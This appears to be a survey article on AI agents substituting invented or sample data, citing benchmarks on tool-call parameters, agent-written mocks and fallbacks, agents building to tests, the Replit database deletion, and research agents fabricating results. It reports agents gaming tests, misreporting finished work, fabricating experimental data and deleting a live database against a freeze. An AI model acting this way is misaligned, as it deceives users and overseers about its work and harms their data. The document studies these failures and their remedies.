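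MemoryPlugin describes a related method for memory systems, where models sometimes output requests to merge or delete records that don't exist. The mem0 system labels the memories 0, 1, 2 and so on in place of their long identifiers, then converts the numbers in the model's output back to those identifiers. MemoryPlugin also advises checking every returned identifier against the set given to the model.

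A list of allowed values gives less protection against a copied example, because an example often contains a valid value. In Chethan's configurations, S4 is the bonding station in an aircraft factory and the tablet compression station in a drug factory. A call copied from an example with S4 would pass the check in either factory, even if the user had asked about a different station.

It also matters whether the right answer is on the list. All 72 questions were about things in the database. If a user asked about a station that the factory didn't have, a required parameter with six permitted values would leave the model no correct choice. Usman's experiment with customer moods suggests that the model might pick one of the six anyway. The lists were also short, with 6 stations in most configurations and 14 in the largest, while a real plant may have hundreds of machines.

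### Tests that leave out a parameter

In the factory questions, the user identified the station but used its ordinary name. Two 2025 benchmarks cover the harder case, where the user gives no information about a required parameter.

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) took existing questions that had a known correct tool call, picked one required parameter, and had a model rewrite each question without it. They used only tools with at least two required parameters so that the request would still be meaningful. The benchmark has 1,062 of these questions, where the model should ask the user for the missing value. It also has 1,295 questions where the model should call the tool and 1,295 where it should admit that it can't answer.

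For each question, the researchers wrote four possible responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a request for more information and a statement that the model can't help. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to each one, adjusting for length. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eight open models scored between 42.7% and 50.9%, and the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, did no better than the one with 7 billion. Many of the models' mistakes on questions with a missing value were unwanted tool calls. Even when a prompt included no tools, the models rated a tool call as the most probable response in 9% to 67% of cases.

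Ross and colleagues suspect the cause is training data with many examples of successful calls and few of models asking for more information. Their training results support this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the correct response over a wrong one, using a separate set of similar questions. After ordinary training on tool calls, the model had scored 49.1%. The preference training raised its score to 70.0% and cut its rate of calling unavailable tools from 19% to 1.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary tool calls hardly changed. A smaller model improved almost as much but lost about four points on ordinary calls.

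In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) had 17 leading models write tool calls themselves, in English, French and Spanish. Some requests contained everything the tool needed. Others left out a parameter, added irrelevant information or gave a value that the model had to convert. All three changes lowered average accuracy. Leaving out a parameter lowered it most, because models tended to make up the missing value when they should have held back the call.

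One of the conversion tests was a request for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometers of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, but the tool accepted only map coordinates. The sample answer in the paper gives a point about 260 kilometers from the town. The call is correctly formatted, and the tool would search the wrong area without reporting an error. The coordinates could be misremembered or invented, but the request contained no example to copy them from.

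The scores are dated. The open models Ross and colleagues tested were Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 and xLAM, and *Phare* tested models available by early 2025. Newer models may ask for missing information more often, though the moods GPT-5.5 made up for Usman's forms suggest the problem remains. Neither benchmark traced the made-up values to a source. To measure example leakage, a test would have to put a known example value in the tool description, leave the real value out of the request and count how often the example value appeared in the call.

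### When a rule requires a tool call

Developers sometimes make an agent more likely to invent inputs by requiring it to call a tool. An agent that answers from its training may give out-of-date prices, so a developer may instruct it to consult a tool before every answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-4.1* warns that a model with this instruction may make up inputs or send null values if it lacks the information for the call. OpenAI gives no error rate but notes that the problem isn't limited to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

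The guide's sample prompt for a fictional phone company shows how the conflict arises. The agent must always call a tool before answering factual questions about a customer's account. The account tool requires a phone number. One of the sample questions is "Why was my last bill so high?", and the customer doesn't give a number. Three demands then conflict:

- The prompt requires a call before any answer.
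- The tool requires a phone number.
- The agent should use only information it really has.

If the agent can only answer or make a call, it has to break one of the three rules. Answering directly breaks the first, and a call with a null value breaks the second because the tool accepts only text. Making up a number breaks the third, and it is the only violation the software can't detect, since the call is valid. It could also do the most damage, because if the number belonged to another customer, the agent might read out that person's bill.

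OpenAI's remedy is to add an exception that tells the agent to ask the user when it doesn't have enough information. The sample prompt includes this exception directly below the rule about calling tools. The run printed in the guide doesn't test it, because the customer asks a different question, about the cost of using a phone in France. To answer that, the agent only needs to look up a policy by topic, and the customer's question supplies the topic.

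The account tool's description gives the phone number format as "(xxx) xxx-xxxx", which shows the layout without providing a number to copy. But the same prompt's example conversation contains realistic data. It describes a family plan with up to five lines and a 10% discount for each additional line, and cites policy document ID-010. If the agent's search for the real family plan returned nothing, it could repeat both the discount and the citation. OpenAI warns that models may reuse sample phrases word for word, but describes the problem as sounding repetitive. If the agent repeated the sample discount to a customer, the company might have to honor an offer it had never made.

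## Mock data and sample outputs in code written by agents

An agent that writes software can put sample data into the program itself. A model that copies a date from its prompt makes one wrong record at a time, but a program with that date in its code will return it to every user until someone changes the code, even if no model is still involved.

### How sample data gets into a working program

Suppose that a company asks an agent for a web page that lists its unpaid invoices. The real invoices are in a billing service, which the agent may not be able to reach while it writes the code. The repository also has a fixture containing the Acme Corp invoice, for use in tests. The finished page could show the Acme invoice for any of these reasons:

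- The agent imports the fixture outside the tests. It needs some invoices to try out the layout, and the fixture has the right fields. If nobody replaces the import, every visitor sees Acme's invoice.
- The agent hard-codes a sample output, which means writing the value directly into the code. If the specification gives "1,250.00 USD" as the total for the Acme invoice, a function that always returns "1,250.00 USD" will match the specification's example.
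- The agent adds a fallback, which is what a program does when its first source of data fails. The page requests the real invoices but shows the sample ones if the request fails.

An imported fixture is usually the easiest kind of mock data to find, because the import line names the file. Many teams also leave the test folder out of the released program, so the import causes an error there. If the agent instead pastes the fixture's records into the page's code, there is no import line to find and no error.

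A hard-coded total passes every test that uses only the Acme invoice. A second test with a different total would expose it, unless the agent adds a special case for that invoice too. A fallback can pass all the tests and stay hidden for months, until the billing service fails.

Files that an agent reads become part of its prompt, so a value copied from a fixture or a specification is example leakage. An agent can also invent sample invoices, which causes the same fault in the page without any leakage. Code can also contain values the model memorized in training, which probably explains many of the stock passwords that Invicti found.

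Sample data is normal in a prototype, where it shows what a page will look like before anyone connects the real source. It becomes an error when people start to rely on the page, or when the agent reports that the page is finished.

### A fallback that raises no error

A short Python function shows how a fallback can hide a failure:

```python
SAMPLE_INVOICES = [
    {"vendor": "Acme Corp", "total": "1,250.00 USD",
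     "due_date": "2025-01-31"},
]

def get_unpaid_invoices():
    try:
        reply = requests.get(BILLING_URL, timeout=5)
        reply.raise_for_status()
        return reply.json()
    except Exception:
        return SAMPLE_INVOICES
```

When something goes wrong, Python raises an exception, which normally stops the program and prints an error message. The request raises one if the billing service doesn't respond within five seconds, and the next line raises one if the service rejects the request, for instance because the company's password has expired. But `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of exception, and the function then returns the sample list. The rest of the program receives a list of invoices either way, with no indication that anything failed. The page loads normally and shows that the company owes Acme Corp 1,250 dollars.

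The same line also catches exceptions caused by mistakes in the code. If the agent never defined `BILLING_URL`, Python raises an exception when it reaches that name, and the function again returns the sample list. The page would have shown Acme's invoice since its first day without ever contacting the billing service. Without `try` and `except`, the mistake would have caused an error the first time anyone opened the page. Tests may not reveal the mistake, because they often replace the function or the service with a mock that always returns a response.

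DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a similar failure. In late 2025 its researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, including Cursor and Replit. In one example, a journal app had a button to summarize the user's entry. The agent had written a placeholder where the summary service needed a real access key, so the request failed, and the app showed a fixed text that began "Today was a good day", whatever the entry was about. In another example from the same kind of app, the program logged the error to the developer console and the page stayed on "Generating...", so the user could at least see that something was wrong.

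DAPLab concluded that agents repeatedly suppress errors and favor code that runs over code that is correct. It sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns but published no rates, so its work shows that silent fallbacks occur in agents' code but not how common they are. The journal app also shows that an agent may use a fallback in place of something it lacks. Nobody had given that agent a key, and it could have asked for one.

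Some fallbacks are sensible. A weather page might show the last forecast it received, as long as it also shows how old the forecast is. The invoice function gives no such warning, and the data it substitutes was never true of the company.

### Mocks in agents' commits

The largest count of mocks in agents' code covers only test files. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) from 2025. They came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that all contained instruction files for coding agents.

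The researchers attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author line named one, such as Claude or Copilot. They then looked for commits that changed test files and, among those, for commits that introduced a new mock:

| | Agents' commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that changed tests | 11,035 (23% of all) | 158,326 (13% of all) |
| Test commits that added a mock | 3,934 (36% of test commits) | 40,966 (26% of test commits) |

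The 36% is a share of agents' test commits, though the paper's abstract loosely describes it as a share of all their commits. Counting all commits, 8% of agents' and 3% of the others added a mock to a test. Some of the "other" commits may contain code from an AI tool not identified in the author line.

Part of the gap comes from differences between projects. The gap was smaller when Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors in the same repositories. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical figures were 27% for agents and 24% for others, which the researchers classed as a negligible effect. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the figures were 36% and 28%, a small effect.

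These figures don't show whether agents put mocks in production code, the code that real users run. The study covered only files whose names or folders marked them as tests, so an Acme fixture imported into the invoice page would not have counted. The search would also have missed a list named `SAMPLE_INVOICES`, even in a test file, because it looked for names containing "dummy", "stub", "mock", "spy" or "fake".

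Mocks are also normal in tests, and some projects ask for them. The instructions for Home Assistant, a home automation program, tell agents to use fixtures with realistic data, and agents added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits to the project. The Browser Use project forbids mocks for anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that project, two of which seemed to break the rule.

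The study matters for production code mainly because it shows that agents add a lot of sample material to repositories, where later work could reuse it. Realistic fixtures make better tests, but if their contents ended up on a finished page, users would find it harder to recognize them as sample data.

### Mocks that run but misrepresent the real component

Even when a mock is used only in tests, a program can pass them all and still fail in use if the mock's preset answers differ from what the real service would return.

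Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, use a payment function to illustrate what a good mock has to get right. The function asks a bank to authorize a charge and tries up to three times if the connection times out. In the test, a mock bank times out on the first call and approves the charge on the second. A correct function then stops, but a faulty one makes a third call even though the bank has already approved the charge. Both versions report success, so the test can catch the faulty one only if it also checks that the bank received exactly two calls. A mock bank that approved every charge at once would run, but it would not test what happens after a timeout.

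To measure how well models write mocks, the researchers assembled 165 tasks from Java and Python projects. They took working tests and removed the mocks, their preset answers, and the checks on how the program called them. Six models and three coding agents then had to write the missing parts. All three agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the researchers could compare the agents with the model working alone.

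The agents were much better than DeepSeek alone at producing Java tests that ran and passed, with pass rates of 71% to 89% compared with 44%. In Python, the pass rate was 87% for DeepSeek alone and 79% to 96% for the agents, whose remaining failures came mostly from running out of time.

The agents' mocks were not consistently more accurate than those the models wrote alone. In Python, 66% of the preset answers that DeepSeek wrote alone matched the reference tests, compared with an average of 54% for the agents. Running out of time can't explain this difference, because the percentages cover only the answers that the agents delivered. In Java, the agents' preset answers were somewhat closer to the reference than the average for the six models. Giving the agents more time produced more tests that ran, but it didn't make the mocks more accurate.

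A test can have more than one valid mock, so an answer that differs from the reference may still be correct. The researchers also deleted the real components' code from the agents' workspace, so the agents had to infer how those components behave. Access to the code might have improved their accuracy. But an agent that writes a mock for an outside billing service often can't see that service's code either, and its test can pass even if it guessed the service's behavior wrong.

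### Building for the tests

An agent can also pass a set of tests without delivering what the user asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied this by asking an agent to recreate a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original table uses the React framework, and the agent had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular, as a library, a package of components that other programs can import.

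The researchers had 222 tests that checked the table's behavior in a browser. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests ran on a demo, a small application that is supposed to import the library and show it in use. The researchers tested GitHub's Copilot CLI agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, under three conditions:

- In the first, the agent had no access to the tests.
- In the second, it could run them, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
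- In the third, it could run them and the instructions omitted that warning.

Each model did the task three times under each condition, for a total of 18 runs. The agent could see the name of each test and whether it had passed, but not the test's code.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo in the finished code used the library for each of four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In some runs, the library had a working version of a feature, but the demo used its own copy instead. In others, a feature existed only in the demo. The table counts a run as bypassing the library if either happened for at least one feature.

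| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Claude Opus 4.7: runs bypassing the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Available, with the warning | 222 | 0 of 3 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Available, without the warning | 222 | 2 of 3 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

When the agents had no access to the tests, they built real but incomplete libraries. With access, they usually scored almost perfectly, but in 7 of 12 runs the demo did some of the work the library was meant to do. The 161 in the table comes from a GPT-5.5 run that had access to the tests but never ran them. It produced a real library with about as many gaps as those built without access.

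Disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests confirmed the audit. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled. In a Claude run where the demo used the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed after the same change.

Neither the test scores nor the agents' final reports revealed this. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had built the component library, but it had put everything in a single application file of 1,758 lines and created no library folder. In another, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Even when Claude's demos used the library throughout, Claude left out the package file needed to publish it and wrote no tests of its own. In every run without access to the tests, it had included the package file and written its own tests.

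The study shows a problem related to hard-coded sample output, in which an agent puts the tested behavior wherever the tests will detect it. Sorting and selection really worked in the demos, so their output was not hard-coded. The agents could not read the tests' code, and only a few test names revealed an expected value, such as a cell height of 34 pixels. A specification with a worked example gives an agent more to copy than these tests did, but the study didn't measure whether agents would copy it.

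The setup may also have made this shortcut unusually easy. The agents had to build a demo before they could run the tests, which gave them an obvious second place to put the code. The paper argues that demos are standard for such libraries and that the instructions clearly asked for reusable parts. Both points are fair, but the results come from only one task and two models.

### A test in which shortcuts were rare

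In September 2026, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reported a more favorable result on a broader set of coding tasks. Parikh gave agents small repositories and one-line instructions. Each repository had a correct way to do the task, a shortcut that would look finished, and a hidden check. The test compared what the agent had changed with what it said it had done.

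Parikh tested 14 configurations, each a model in a particular agent program. Three were Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and the other eleven were models in OpenCode. Each configuration did six tasks three times, and 12 of those 18 runs offered a shortcut. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI twice took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Most configurations never did this.

Ma and colleagues asked agents to build a large library from scratch and let them run the tests as often as they liked. Parikh's tasks were small, and the hidden check gave the agents no score to improve. Parikh also counted only shortcuts that the agent presented as finished work, not ones it admitted to. The models Parikh tested included newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5. Any of these differences could explain Parikh's better result. Parikh's paper does not describe the shortcuts as involving sample data.

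Twelve runs are too few to show that a configuration never takes such shortcuts. A configuration that takes them in 10% of runs would still have a 28% chance of taking none in 12 independent runs (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), and one that takes them in 20% of runs would have about a 7% chance. At 95% confidence, zero in 12 rules out only rates above about 22%.

Small differences between configurations mean little for the same reason. If two configurations have the same true rate and produce two cases between them, both cases will come from the same configuration nearly half the time. A score of two against zero is therefore weak evidence that one is more reliable. The 168 runs across all 14 configurations better support the claim that agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the task as done on these tasks, but repeating a task three times adds little information about other tasks.

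A few runs can show that a behavior is common. When GPT-5.5 had access to the tests in *Building to the Test*, it bypassed the library in five of six runs. If the true rate for that task were 10%, the chance of at least five bypasses in six runs would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The agents in Parikh's study differed more in how they responded to false claims. In six runs per configuration, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along every time without mentioning the conflict, while Claude Code and three of the models in OpenCode never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six runs in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode, so a result for a model in one program may not hold in another. These differences could matter for sample data if, for example, a user wrongly insists that a test database holds real customer data.

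### The Replit incident

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells a tool for building software, deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was developing. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. According to Fortune (2025), the agent erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable".

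The figure of 4,000 fictional records comes from a Cybernews article, which the AI Incident Database lists as *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025). Fortune's article doesn't mention fictional records. Other reports describe false data several days before the deletion, although the Cybernews headline could suggest that the agent invented these users to replace the people it had deleted. In the Gizmodo article *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil writes that by the fourth day the agent had invented people and begun to overwrite real entries with fake ones. It had also written a second, fake algorithm that made the application appear to work. By Gil's count, the deletion came on day eight. TechTarget quotes a post in which Lemkin complained that the agent kept hiding bugs "by creating fake data, fake reports".

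If the reports are accurate, the records were clearly a form of data substitution, but none of the reports shows that the records came from an example. The reports don't include the full prompts or the project's earlier files, which we would need to check whether the names came from a fixture, a sample in the instructions or neither. An agent that needs thousands of user records will probably write a short script to generate them, in which case most of the records would not be copies of any single example.

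SaaStr says its team had not realized that the development and live versions of the application shared one database. This could explain how fictional people ended up among real ones. Developers often fill a test database with made-up users to see how an application behaves, and in a shared database those users would appear alongside real customers. But the shared database wouldn't explain the fake reports. Replit responded to the incident by giving applications separate databases for development and live use.

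The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. It said afterward that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, but its statement about the rollback was wrong. Most of the public record consists of Lemkin's posts and screenshots of such replies from the agent.

SaaStr, which went on to build five applications that it now runs for real users, describes sample data as a routine problem in *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*. The guide advises beginners to let a coding tool spend 10 to 15 minutes on something ambitious, then click on everything for an hour and expect that "most features will have fake data". Fake data is unsurprising in such a quick prototype, but the guide reports a more serious problem in longer projects, where agents also make up data and test results and then report that everything is working. It doesn't count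 how often this happens, but it estimates that a real application takes about a month to build and that testing takes up 60% of that time.

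## Invented or simulated data when research agents cannot get the real data

A research agent writes code, runs experiments or analyzes data, and often writes a paper about the results. Before it has any results, a download may fail, a simulation may crash, or a calculation may need more time than the agent has. Some agents then make up data and continue. The invoice page showed sample data because of a fallback in its code, but a research agent can create the substitute data itself as it works. The made-up values may then appear in a table or a paper with no sign that anything failed.

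### From a failed run to a finished file

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers, on subjects such as plasmas, atomic nuclei and quantum optics. For each task, the agent received the paper and a list of required outputs. It had to write the simulation from scratch, run it, and save the numbers as CSV files. Physicists had already reproduced each paper's results, so an automated grader could compare the agent's numbers with theirs.

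In several tasks, agents fabricated the output in the same sequence:

1. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, but the code crashed, ran too slowly or failed to settle on an answer.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent filled the output files using a simplified formula, a fitted curve or hard-coded values.
3. The files had the required format, so it was hard to tell from them that the simulation had not produced the numbers.

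One of these tasks used the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating how many interacting quantum particles behave. The method improves an approximate answer by sweeping back and forth through the system. The agent's code seemed to have all the right parts, but its sweeps only repeated the warm-up step. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential decay curves with a hard-coded decay rate, without using the simulation. In several figures, the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

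Qiu and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and an agent program, running each one three times on every task. The table shows average scores out of 100:

| Agent program and model | Understanding the method | Delivering the required files | Accuracy of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78 | 92 | 21 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72 | 90 | 16 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 62 | 81 | 11 |
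| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 | 84 | 9 |
| OpenCode, Minimax 2.7 | 56 | 86 | 10 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 51 | 67 | 11 |

The agents usually delivered the files, but most of the numbers in them were wrong. No agent successfully reproduced a paper, which required scoring above 90 on all three of these measures and on code correctness.

Qiu and colleagues report that fabrication was strongly correlated with very low data accuracy, but they give neither a coefficient nor the number of tasks in which agents fabricated data. Low accuracy alone doesn't show that an agent made up its data, because many wrong numbers came from ordinary mistakes. In one task, the code left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, which turned an entire array of results into "not a number" errors. In another, a missing step moved a laser pulse out of the time window, so almost every intensity came out as zero.

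In the quantum task, the agent generated the substitute data from a formula it chose. The source of the decay rates is unknown. The agent had the whole paper in its prompt and could have copied published numbers, but copied numbers should have been much closer to the correct ones. This was therefore clearly data substitution, and there is no evidence of example leakage.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

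*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, May 2025), an earlier benchmark, gives a much higher-profile figure in its abstract, which says that coding agents often produced fabricated or invalid experimental results, "e.g., in 80% of the cases". The benchmark contains 201 machine-learning research tasks, but this figure comes from only ten of them, which the researchers selected from workshops at a 2025 conference. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was asked to run the experiments for ten research proposals. For eight of them, it reported results based on "synthesized or placeholder data".

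The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten tasks. Even if they were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 44% to 97%. The model is also nearly two years old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

The count of eight came from an automated judge that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to review the agent's code and logs. The two models' judgments could differ widely. When they rated the scientific soundness of ten complete papers by another version of the system, Gemini's scores averaged 2.0 out of 10 and Claude's averaged 5.6.

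Human reviewers also found signs of fabrication. One noticed that a paper gave random sampling a score of 0.65 when it should have been close to 0.5. In a further analysis, people checked the evidence that automated judges had flagged in ten papers from each of two research systems. They confirmed faked experimental results in more than half of each system's papers, and in almost all of those from AI Scientist v2. They reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so they could have missed other cases.

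Chen and colleagues traced one case through the agent's logs and found much the same sequence as in the physics tasks. The experiment failed to run, and the agent generated simulated results instead. A human reviewer had already become suspicious because the paper's measure of fit was unrealistically good.

In that case, the data came from a simulation. For the other seven tasks, Chen and colleagues don't separate simulated values from placeholders or trace where any placeholders came from. An agent could have copied a placeholder from an example in its instructions, recalled it from training or invented it. The 80% figure is therefore a rate of data substitution in a small sample and can't be used as a rate of example leakage.

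### Substitution when the real data was available

Agents sometimes replace data that they could have used. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers without human help. The systems had to develop a program that classified sequences of colored shapes as "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The researchers created the task and the data, so the systems were very unlikely to have seen either in training.

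The experiment was meant to catch systems that looked at the test answers while training. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that something was wrong. Each system did the task 20 times.

Neither system looked at the test answers, but both sometimes changed the data. Agent Laboratory used only a subset of the test data in one run and generated a new dataset in another. AI Scientist v2 used subsets or newly generated data in five runs, and in four of them it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, far above the limit. Newly generated data would not contain the flipped labels, which probably explains the high scores.

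The two Agent Laboratory papers did not disclose the change, and neither did some of the AI Scientist v2 papers. A reader of such a paper would assume the accuracy applied to the original data.

An unusually high score was not a reliable sign of generated data. The Agent Laboratory run with the generated dataset had an accuracy of 66%, below its limit of 70%, and the researchers found the problem only by inspecting the run. Agent Laboratory's run with a subset scored 71%, which could easily happen by chance if the subset had slightly fewer flipped labels than the full test set.

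In these runs, the data was on the same computer and the prompt included a script to load it, so no download had failed. In the run with the generated dataset, the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues suggest that the systems' internal scoring favors quick approaches that appear to perform well. In a separate experiment, AI Scientist v2 sometimes generated its own dataset when its research plan didn't name one, even though suitable datasets were available.

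Using a subset without saying so is misleading, but it isn't data substitution because the data is still real. The systems did substitute data when they wrote code to generate datasets. Luo and colleagues don't report that any of the generated records were copied from an example, and the systems are unlikely to have recalled them from memory because the task was made up.

Readers are unlikely to find such changes from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for four other kinds of flaw in research projects by the two systems, such as reporting only the best of several results. Half of the projects had the flaw in question, in some cases because the researchers had planted it. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code. Even with those, it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects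 without the flaw.

### Telling an agent not to invent data

Telling agents not to fabricate results often doesn't work. The tasks in *PRBench* explicitly banned hard-coded outputs. Chen and colleagues also found that Claude Code still fabricated results after they told it not to.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe what made such an instruction more effective. Their system starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method. After the experiments, a writing agent drafts a new paper about the result and revises it in response to comments from an AI reviewer.

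The reviewer's comments were a major cause of fabrication. The reviewer might ask for more ablation studies, which remove or change parts of a method to measure how much each part contributes. The writing agent often responded by inventing the studies, and its review score went up. The reviewer saw only the paper, so it couldn't tell that nobody had run them.

To stop the agent from inventing results, the researchers added an instruction for requests it couldn't meet, which ended "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS." They also gave it a structured summary of the real results, with a detailed description of each experiment. The summary was particularly important because, even with the instruction, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough real ones to report.

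The developers base this comparison on their experience building the system. They don't report how often the agent invented data under each condition, so we can't tell how much either remedy helped. Fabrication continued after both changes, and two of the three papers the researchers released describe additional experiments that never took place. These invented experiments were in secondary analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

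Papers with more fabrication could receive higher review scores. The researchers chose the three released papers from 18 that the system had written. In one case, they chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims.

Qiu and colleagues offer a different explanation for why instructions fail. They suggest that agents drift away from their instructions during long tasks, as they repeatedly write, run and debug code. If so, a reminder just before the agent writes its output might help. But a reminder would not provide missing results, so an agent that lacks the results for an ablation study a reviewer requested would still have to leave the request unmet or make something up. Both explanations could be true, and neither study tested them separately.

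The source of the invented ablation studies is unknown. The writing agent had the files of the original paper, and papers of this kind often contain ablation tables. The agent could have used such a table as an unintended example, copying its layout, its numbers or both. Miyai and colleagues don't report comparing the invented numbers with the original paper, so example leakage is possible but unconfirmed.

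### Making a failed source return a failure

Developers can also change what happens when an agent can't get the data. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe how they did this after finding invented data in their own systems for climate and environmental research. They list 28 incidents in four systems they had developed since 2023.

In two of these systems, agents responded to a failed download by filling variables with random numbers. The variables had names like those of real climate model output. A made-up line of Python shows how little this takes:

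```python
tas = rng.normal(288, 15, size=(12, 180, 360))
```

Climate researchers commonly use `tas` for air temperature near the ground. The line creates 12 monthly maps of random temperatures with an average of 288 kelvin, or about 15 °C. Any code that uses `tas` afterward will run normally. A map of these values would look like static, but an average over a region would look plausible.

In one incident, an agent tried every route to a cloud archive of climate data before reaching a page that required payment. It couldn't pay, and it invented the fields it couldn't download. A person noticed the invention when reading the final response.

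During early development, the systems also produced made-up lookup tables and synthetic climatologies (records of average conditions over many years). They presented these with high confidence and cited real datasets as the source, although the values did not come from those datasets. A reader who checked the citation would find that the dataset existed and might look no further.

Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced two rules in response:

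- If the agent's code fills a variable named like model output from a random-number generator, a checker stops the code before it runs. The checker has already caught this in practice.
- If a tool can't reach its real source, it must return an explicit failure that has low confidence and names what is missing. Synthetic fallbacks are no longer allowed.

The second rule covers more cases because it doesn't depend on how the agent would have made the substitute data. A checker that looks for random numbers would miss the decay curves in the physics task, for example. The researchers also recommend checking for hard-coded arrays of results, but an agent could still generate the results with a formula.

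The failure must be explicit because an agent can misread an empty result, as the factory agent did. In one session, a climate data request returned an empty table, and the system wrote a fluent answer with no data behind it. In another, a software update broke the literature search tool, and the system recorded the crash as an empty search result 28 times and answered without the literature. A disaster database returned no records for a coastal city prone to storm surges because its location data had gaps, and a user could take the empty result to mean that the city was safe.

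A failure record can also prevent conclusions that the data doesn't support. One report needed daily figures, such as the number of days with dangerous heat and humidity, but the system had only monthly averages. The report still included conclusions about daily conditions. The system now first checks whether the necessary table exists and, if it doesn't, returns a record marked "unavailable".

An agent may also replace missing data with real data of a different kind. In one study, a system selected ten climate models, three of them because they were detailed enough to represent the region's mountains. In a later session, it replaced those three with less detailed versions and still described the result as "the ten selected models". A rule against synthetic data would not cover this. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore recommend that data services report what the agent requested, what it received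 and what is missing, and that developers set a policy on which substitutions are acceptable.

The false values came from different sources. A generator produced the random numbers, although a model that chose 288 as their average had presumably learned that figure in training. The researchers traced another number, a distance of "approximately 392 kilometres" from an inland city to the coast, to the model's prior knowledge. It was roughly correct, but it wasn't in the supplied data. The researchers don't explain where the values in the lookup tables came from, and they don't attribute any of the 28 incidents to an example in a prompt.

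The list shows that these failures happen in working systems, but not how common they are. Kuznetsov and colleagues included incidents they could document, kept few records in the early years, and warn against inferring rates. They also don't report error rates before and after the new rules, so the case for explicit failure rests mainly on reasoning.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

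An unsupported number in an agent's paper isn't necessarily invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown* to find out whether agents had made up their numbers or reported real ones incorrectly. In the benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers, and the automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

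The judge's individual verdicts pointed to poor reporting. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code, and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced to recorded results. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Papers failed only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values.

The researchers then traced individual numbers. They took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and compared each one with the files in which the agent had saved its results. A number counted as traceable only if a file gave that value for the quantity that the paper described:

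| What the researchers found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The value belonged to the result described | 158 |
| The value appeared only for something else | 47 |
| The value did not appear in the files | 6 |
| The number was a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. That is a share of the unsupported numbers only, and most numbers in the sample were supported. It is unrelated to the 80% in *MLR-Bench*, which is the share of research tasks with invalid results.

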